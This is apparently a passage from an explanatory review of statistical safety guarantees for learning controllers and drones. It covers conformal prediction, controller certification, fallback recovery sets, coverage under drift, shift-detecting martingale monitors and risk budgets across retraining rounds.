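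The certificate applies to the controller as a whole, over a stated mix of operating conditions. It does not certify individual conditions inside the boundary. A neural network turns a summary of the search into a predicted risk p that the controller is unsafe, which here means that it fails in more than 5 per cent of conditions drawn from the mix. The researchers calibrate p on 500 other controllers, which they test in fresh random conditions because the boundary search over-represents rare ones. A safe controller gets a calibration score of 0 and an unsafe one gets 1 − p. With α = 0.1, the threshold q is the 451st smallest score. The rule is then:

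- If p + q is at most 0.05, deploy the new controller.
- If p is above 0.05, reject it.
- Otherwise, abstain and use the fallback.

A controller can pass only if q is at most 0.05. If 50 or more of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe and have a predicted risk below 0.95, q exceeds 0.05 and the method deploys nothing. When it does deploy controllers, the theorem limits the probability that a new controller is both unsafe and deployed to 10 per cent. This guarantee is weak if few controllers are unsafe. For example, if only 8 per cent were unsafe, deploying all of them would satisfy it.

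The team tested the method on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant often used as a benchmark. On average, 4.4 per cent of the deployed controllers failed, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative in the main comparison. The method reached a definite decision on 88.6 per cent of controllers. The theorem does not directly limit the measured failure rate, because its 10 per cent is a share of all controllers, not just those deployed.

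The advantage was smaller against a search that used only the first two terms of the formula. When both methods decided on 85 per cent of controllers, 4.8 per cent of deployments failed under the new search and 7.2 per cent under the simpler one. The new search used 152 simulated runs per controller, the simpler one used 185, and two other methods used 280 and 320. Without the option to abstain, the failure rate rose to 16.4 per cent. When operating conditions differed from the assumed mix by 30 per cent, 19.4 per cent of deployed controllers failed. Continual recalibration reduced this to 9.2 per cent.

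Simulation avoids hidden outcomes here because a rejected controller can still run in the simulator, which shows whether the rejection was right. But the certificate is only as reliable as the simulator. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running new controllers in shadow mode, where a controller computes its actions without carrying them out. Shadow mode does not show how the plant would have responded to those actions.

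### What a fallback must guarantee

An alarm is useful only if the system can carry out the fallback safely from its current state. Sinha and colleagues require that the fallback lead to a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can remain safe indefinitely using only the sensors that still work. A drone that has landed in a field is in a recovery set because it no longer needs to see obstacles. The drone must also be able to reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite wind and ordinary errors in its position estimate.

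To ensure this, the planner computes two plans at every step, one for the task and one that leads to the recovery set without using the vision system. Both must begin with the same move, so that if the alarm sounds after that move, the drone can follow the rest of the second plan. Otherwise, the planner computes two new plans from the new position.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it could not safely land, such as a busy road. It kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a path from which it could land on the far side. A drone using another planner looked for a landing path only after its vision had failed, and came down on the strip.

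The requirement also means that a drone must stay away from places where it has no safe retreat, however informative the data there and however good the alarm. The same requirement applies to handing control to a person, because the drone must stay safe on its own until the person takes over.

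## Rare failures, changing conditions and repeated rounds

A fleet can keep its overall risk at 1 per cent even if the risk on one street is 20 per cent. Suppose it makes 10,000 flights, 400 of them along a street where the wind swirls around a tower. If 80 of those 400 flights end in a violation and only 20 of the other 9,600 do, the fleet has 100 violations, or 1 per cent of all flights. A marginal guarantee allows this, whereas a conditional guarantee would limit the risk to 1 per cent in every situation separately, including on each street and at each wind speed.

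### What a guarantee can promise for each place

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why a useful conditional guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data. No two flights meet exactly the same wind, so the records can't rule out a sudden jump in the errors at one particular wind speed. A method whose guarantee holds at every wind speed, whatever the distribution of the data, must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost all of them. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), similar results hold for estimating only the average outcome in each situation.

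Barber and colleagues then studied a weaker requirement, a miss rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. Ordinary conformal prediction meets this requirement when run at the stricter level αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one group, that group's miss rate is then at most αδ/δ = α. For a street with 4 per cent of the flights and α = 0.01, the stricter level is 0.0004, which takes 2,499 calibration flights and widens the intervals everywhere. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better if it has to meet the requirement for every group of that size.

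The operator can do better by defining the groups in advance and giving each its own threshold. At α = 0.01, the street needs 99 calibration flights, which the fleet will have after about 2,475 flights across the city. That is nearly as many as before, but the rest of the city keeps its narrow intervals. The operator could also send 99 flights down the street deliberately. With a 20 per cent risk of violation, about 20 of them would end in one, but extra clearance would prevent many of these violations and still let the drone record its forecast errors.

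Each further division requires more data. Fifty streets require 4,950 flights, and using separate thresholds for three kinds of weather triples that number. Localised methods avoid fixed boundaries between groups by giving more weight to calibration flights near the new one, but they too need enough nearby flights.

The most useful advance would be a guarantee that covers dangerous streets nobody had identified beforehand. It would have to rest on an assumption engineers can check, such as that risk changes gradually from one street to the next. Angelopoulos (2026) gives a more limited result, which adjusts a model so that its average prediction in each named group is close to the group's average outcome. His bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, so it is 12.5 times as large for a street with 4 per cent of flights as for a group with half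 of them.

### A one-in-a-million target

A finite conformal threshold for a target error rate α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, so a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999. A fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day would need almost three years to collect them, and by then its software and surroundings would have changed.

Even with this many flights, the guarantee would hold only on average. The threshold would be the single largest recorded error, and there would be a 37 per cent chance that the true miss rate exceeded one in a million and a 5 per cent chance that it exceeded three in a million. By the formula of Hultberg and colleagues, a one-in-a-million limit that holds at all sample sizes with 95 per cent confidence needs about 7.2 million labels before it gives any useful set.

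Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, reduce the data requirement by extrapolating from the largest errors on record. They choose a high level u, such as the one that 5 per cent of calibration errors exceed, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the errors above it. This is a standard model for the tail of a distribution, with a scale σ and a shape ξ. The estimated threshold is

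q = u + (σ/ξ) × ((s/α)^ξ − 1)

where s is the share of errors above u. Suppose 50 of 1,000 wind errors exceed 1 metre and the fitted scale is 0.3 metres. For α = 0.0001, a shape of 0.25 gives a threshold of 5.5 metres, while a shape close to zero gives 2.9 metres. Fifty errors can't reliably distinguish these two shapes. Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead of the estimate itself.

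In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and tolerances as low as one in 100,000, the simple estimate often fell short of the target coverage. The most cautious version reached the target in nearly every scenario, but its computation had numerical problems in up to 85 per cent of runs with 1,000 cases and the smallest tolerance.

The team also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At α = 0.0001 ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals, while the new method gave finite ones that met the target with every forecasting model. Meeting the target is weak evidence at such a small tolerance, because intervals that failed exactly as often as intended would be exceeded only 1.4 times in 38 years on average. Intervals that failed twice as often would have a 23 per cent chance of being exceeded once or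 not at all.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on certain assumptions. For a drone, the hardest assumption to defend is that the rarest errors are larger versions of ordinary ones. That may be true of errors caused by gusts, but missing a power line that the vision system never learned to detect does not lie on the tail of its usual errors. Evidence about which failures follow a smooth tail would show operators where they can use the method.

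### Severity weights, near misses and simulation

Operators can also weight each violation by its severity. Suppose an injury counts as 1 and a near miss as 0.0001, and the operator tolerates an average loss of 0.000001 per flight, equivalent to one injury in a million flights or one near miss in a hundred. Conformal risk control treats the next, unseen flight as having the worst possible loss, 1, so the operator still needs 999,999 calibration flights even if none of them had any loss. Weighting makes the limit reflect harm better but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. It also requires assuming that 10,000 near misses are as bad as one injury.

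Counting only near misses reduces the amount of data needed. At the earlier ratio of one accident per 1,000 near misses, a limit of one near miss in 1,000 flights corresponds to one accident in a million and requires only 999 calibration flights. But accidents are too rare to give a precise ratio. With three accidents in 3,000 near misses, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about one in 4,800 to one in 340, which implies an accident rate between 0.2 and 2.9 in a million. A separate ratio for exploratory flights would be particularly valuable, since the operator wants to justify the risk of those flights.

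Simulation can supply a million flights overnight, but using them to estimate the real failure rate assumes that failures are equally frequent in simulated and real flights. The two rates can differ by as much as the total variation distance between simulated and real flights, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is 0.001, the real failure rate could be 1,000 in a million higher than the simulated one. To support a one-in-a-million claim with simulation, engineers would have to show that the distance is below one in a million, which again takes a vast number of real flights. Simulation is better suited to moderate tolerances, or to finding failures that engineers then fix.

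### How far coverage can fall when conditions drift

The same distance limits the harm from gradual change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case a fixed weight w(i) between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1. They prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w(i) d(i) / (1 + Σ w(i))

where d(i) measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If the cases are independent, d(i) is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two cases. The sum is the coverage gap, the most coverage that the drift can cost.

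Suppose the wind changes so that a past flight's distance from the next flight grows by 0.001 with each flight back in time. With 100 equally weighted calibration flights and α = 0.1, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, so coverage is at least 80 per cent. With 400 flights, the gap could be as large as 40 points because the extra flights are older.

Giving older flights less weight reduces this loss. If each flight counts 5 per cent less than the one after it, the gap for the same 400 flights falls to 3.8 points, but the sample is then only about as informative as 39 equally weighted flights. Shrinking the weights faster reduces the gap further, but once each flight counts 10 per cent less than the next, the scores from past flights have too little total weight to give a finite interval.

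Rare failures make this conflict much worse. At α = 0.01, the intervals stay finite only if each flight has more than 99 per cent of the next flight's weight. With the same drift, the gap is then almost 20 percentage points, which makes a 1 per cent limit meaningless. To keep the gap to one point, the wind would have to change about 20 times more slowly. A guarantee against rare failures therefore needs a long record from conditions that have hardly changed.

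Barber and colleagues show on Australian electricity data that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90 per cent for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to 90 per cent. Choosing the weights does not require knowing how conditions are changing, and using them does not reduce coverage if nothing changes. But they cannot replace recorded selection probabilities when a learner abruptly changes what it selects. If the learner raises the share of city flights from 10 to 80 per cent, the distance is 0.7, and the bound on the coverage gap is about 90 points.

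An operator also can't compute the bound without knowing the distances. A method for estimating an upper limit on them from one fleet's own record would make the bound usable as a safety margin. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) adapts the weights to the data, but acknowledges that the distances, which then depend on the weights, can't be computed from a single stream. It doesn't prove an upper limit on the distances for the weights it uses.

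### Detecting a change with a conformal martingale

If operators can't bound the drift in advance, they can at least watch for it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, monitor a deployed model with a conformal martingale, a betting process like the one that Xu and colleagues used for labelling. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. After each flight, compute the p-value p of the forecast error among all errors so far, which is low when the error is large.
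2. Multiply the wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + b(p − 0.5), where the monitor has chosen b from −1, 0 and 1 before the flight.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches a limit c.

If the errors are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1/c.

With b = −1 the monitor bets on large errors. If every error after a change ranks in the top fifth of earlier errors, the monitor's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.4 per flight and rises from 1 to 100 in about 14 flights. If the change only eliminates the smallest fifth of errors, reaching 100 takes about 64 flights. When conditions are stable, the same bet typically loses about 4 per cent of the wealth per flight, so the monitor spreads its wealth over the three bets and keeps moving some between them.

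Prinster and colleagues compared their monitor with an earlier betting method that tracks the miss rate directly, with both limited to a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. After a concept shift, their monitor raised the alarm after an average of 116 cases on medical spending data, 190 on bicycle hire data and 173 on superconductor data. The earlier method took 537, 603 and 803. A drone can have an accident within 116 flights, so the monitor limits how long a guarantee that no longer holds stays in use but doesn't prevent the first accidents.

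Detection can be slower when the change comes late. As new errors join the record, they start to look normal, which weakens the evidence of a change. A monitor can avoid this by comparing every error with a fixed set of old ones, but *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that the median delay of one such monitor grew about ninefold when the shift followed 4,000 normal observations. For a fleet that flies for years, a limit on the delay that doesn't depend on when the change occurs would be more useful than faster detection of early changes.

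### The learner's own shift and concept shift

An active learner can set off a basic monitor even when the world has not changed. In the earlier example, every error between tall buildings was larger than every error in open country. When the learner raises the share of flights between buildings from 10 to 80 per cent, large errors become more common, and the monitor's wealth reaches 100 after about 17 flights.

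The right response to a shift depends on its cause. If the learner's choices caused it, the operator only has to reweight the old errors. If worn propellers caused it, reweighting doesn't help, and the operator should use the fallback where necessary and calibrate again. An operator who mistakes propeller wear for an effect of the learner's choices will keep flying with intervals that are too narrow. Mistaking the learner's effect for wear wastes useful data and money.

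Prinster and colleagues use two monitors to separate the causes. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks the errors. When the first detects a shift, the second starts weighting the calibration cases to match the new inputs.

| Input monitor | Weighted error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Change in inputs that weighting can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Change in inputs too extreme to correct |
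| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

In a test on the medical data, coverage stayed above 90 per cent even though the inputs changed. The unweighted monitor raised a needless alarm, while the weighted one raised none and its intervals became narrower.

With active learning, however, the input monitor may be in alarm most of the time, because the learner keeps changing the inputs. If the propellers wear out during the same weeks, both monitors give an alarm, and the table wrongly lists the inputs as the cause. WATCH estimates its weights from the data, but a drone that records its selection probabilities could use exact weights. An alarm from the error monitor would then indicate a cause other than the learner. The paper's experiments did not include a learner that chose its own data, so testing this combination would be directly relevant to safe data collection.

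The theory also requires that each new case depend only on the values of the earlier ones, not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a later version of the paper, which gives a counterexample to the original theorem with three observations. Their experiments meet the condition, but a learner that gives more weight to recent flights would violate it.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) adds a third answer, "incomparable", for cases where old and new inputs overlap too little to tell whether the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. The system should then collect data or reset its reference. An active learner that enters unexplored regions will often face this case. In 40 simulated runs, Oda's monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type of change, but it needed 500 to 1,650 observations. Oda's reimplementation of WATCH reacted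 to sharp changes within 34 to 103 observations, but missed three of five subtler ones when set to avoid false alarms. Oda also found that retraining after a harmless change in the inputs, as a wrong diagnosis could prompt, used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Monitors that share data with the learner

A monitor can also fail because it uses the same feedback as a model that keeps learning. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasts of the next 96 time steps, made at every step. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so their errors are strongly dependent even when conditions don't change. In a simulation where at most three of 60 runs should have raised a false alarm, two or three did when every forecast had fresh outcomes, but 58 or 59 did when forecasts shared outcomes. Scoring only every 96th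 forecast restored the guarantee when the error model was correct, but allowed far fewer checks.

A learner that keeps adapting can also make a real change harder to detect. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, the adaptive model absorbed it within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal. A detector monitoring a frozen copy of the original model raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while the same detector raised none when applied to the adaptive model's errors. Keeping a frozen copy is therefore a useful precaution for a fleet that retrains often, and it takes few resources. Resetting the adaptive model after an alarm sometimes made its forecasts diverge, so the response to an alarm also needs testing.

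### Fifty rounds at 1 per cent

Small risks in each round add up over a deployment. Suppose a fleet makes one exploratory flight per round and retrains its model afterwards. If each flight has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, the expected number of violations over fifty rounds is 0.5. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent. Without independence, it can be anything from 1 per cent, if violations occur in either every round or none, to 50 per cent, if no deployment has more than one.

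The operator can keep the chance of any violation over the whole deployment below 1 per cent, without assuming independence, by limiting the risk in each round to 0.02 per cent. Each threshold then needs at least 4,999 calibration cases instead of 99.

An operator with a lifetime budget of 0.5 expected violations can also vary the risk from round to round. The next table assumes that each percentage point of risk yields data worth one unit in every later round. The last column shows what happens if the operator's model underestimates the risk by half in the first ten rounds, when it has the least data.

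| Plan | Value of data | Expected violations | If early risk is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1% in all 50 rounds | 1,225 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Early: 5% in rounds 1–10 | 2,225 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Late: 5% in rounds 41–50 | 225 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Using the risk budget early yields almost twice as much value as spreading it evenly across rounds, but the whole budget is then used while the risk estimates are least accurate. If the operator instead flies safely for five rounds and takes the 5 per cent risks in rounds 6 to 15, the value falls by only 11 per cent, to 1,975, and the expected violations in the bad case fall from 1.0 to 0.75. Using the budget late makes little sense unless the data will also be used for a later model. These figures assume that taking five times the risk yields five times as much data, and diminishing returns would favour spreading the budget more evenly.

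If the operator doesn't know how many rounds there will be, the allowances have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. Oda recommends this for false alarms when a monitor restarts after every alarm, with the allowance for restart r proportional to 1/r². With a total of 5 per cent, the first monitor gets 3 per cent and the tenth 0.03 per cent, so the wealth needed for an alarm rises from 33 to about 3,300. This delays alarms only modestly, because wealth grows exponentially after a change. The same schedule for violations would require a lot of calibration data. With a total budget of 0.5, the 50th round would get 0.012 per cent and need more than 8,000 calibration cases. Operators lack a rule that adjusts the remaining budget as risk estimates improve and still limits the lifetime total.

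### Retraining and reused calibration data

Each retrained model needs a new threshold. Engineers can compute it from the same calibration flights if they have not used those flights to train or choose models. The guarantee then holds for each round on its own, but the rounds are not independent, because an unrepresentative calibration set affects all of them.

Suppose a model stays the same for 50 rounds with α = 0.01. The chance of three or more violations is 1.4 per cent if the operator collects 99 fresh calibration flights in each round, and 3.6 per cent if the operator reuses one set of 99 throughout. The expected number of violations is 0.5 either way, and reuse lowers the chance of at least one from 39.5 to 33.6 per cent. With reuse, therefore, fewer deployments have any violations, but those that do have more of them on average. Fresh data for every round would prevent this but take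 4,950 flights instead of 99.

Over many rounds, it is also hard to keep calibration results from influencing what data engineers collect next or which model they keep. Each decision influenced this way reintroduces the selection bias discussed earlier, so engineers need new calibration flights.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) attempts a guarantee for the whole of a single deployment of a language model that either answers or abstains. It argues that the user needs the limit to hold at every round of this deployment, not just on average over many hypothetical ones. Like the labelling method of Xu and colleagues, its method uses betting to gather evidence about each candidate threshold, and the model answers only at a threshold with enough evidence behind it. In the paper's tests, this was the only one of ten methods that always kept the guarantee without refusing to act. A comparable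 result for a robot would have to handle actions that change what the robot sees next, as well as violations too rare to provide much evidence.
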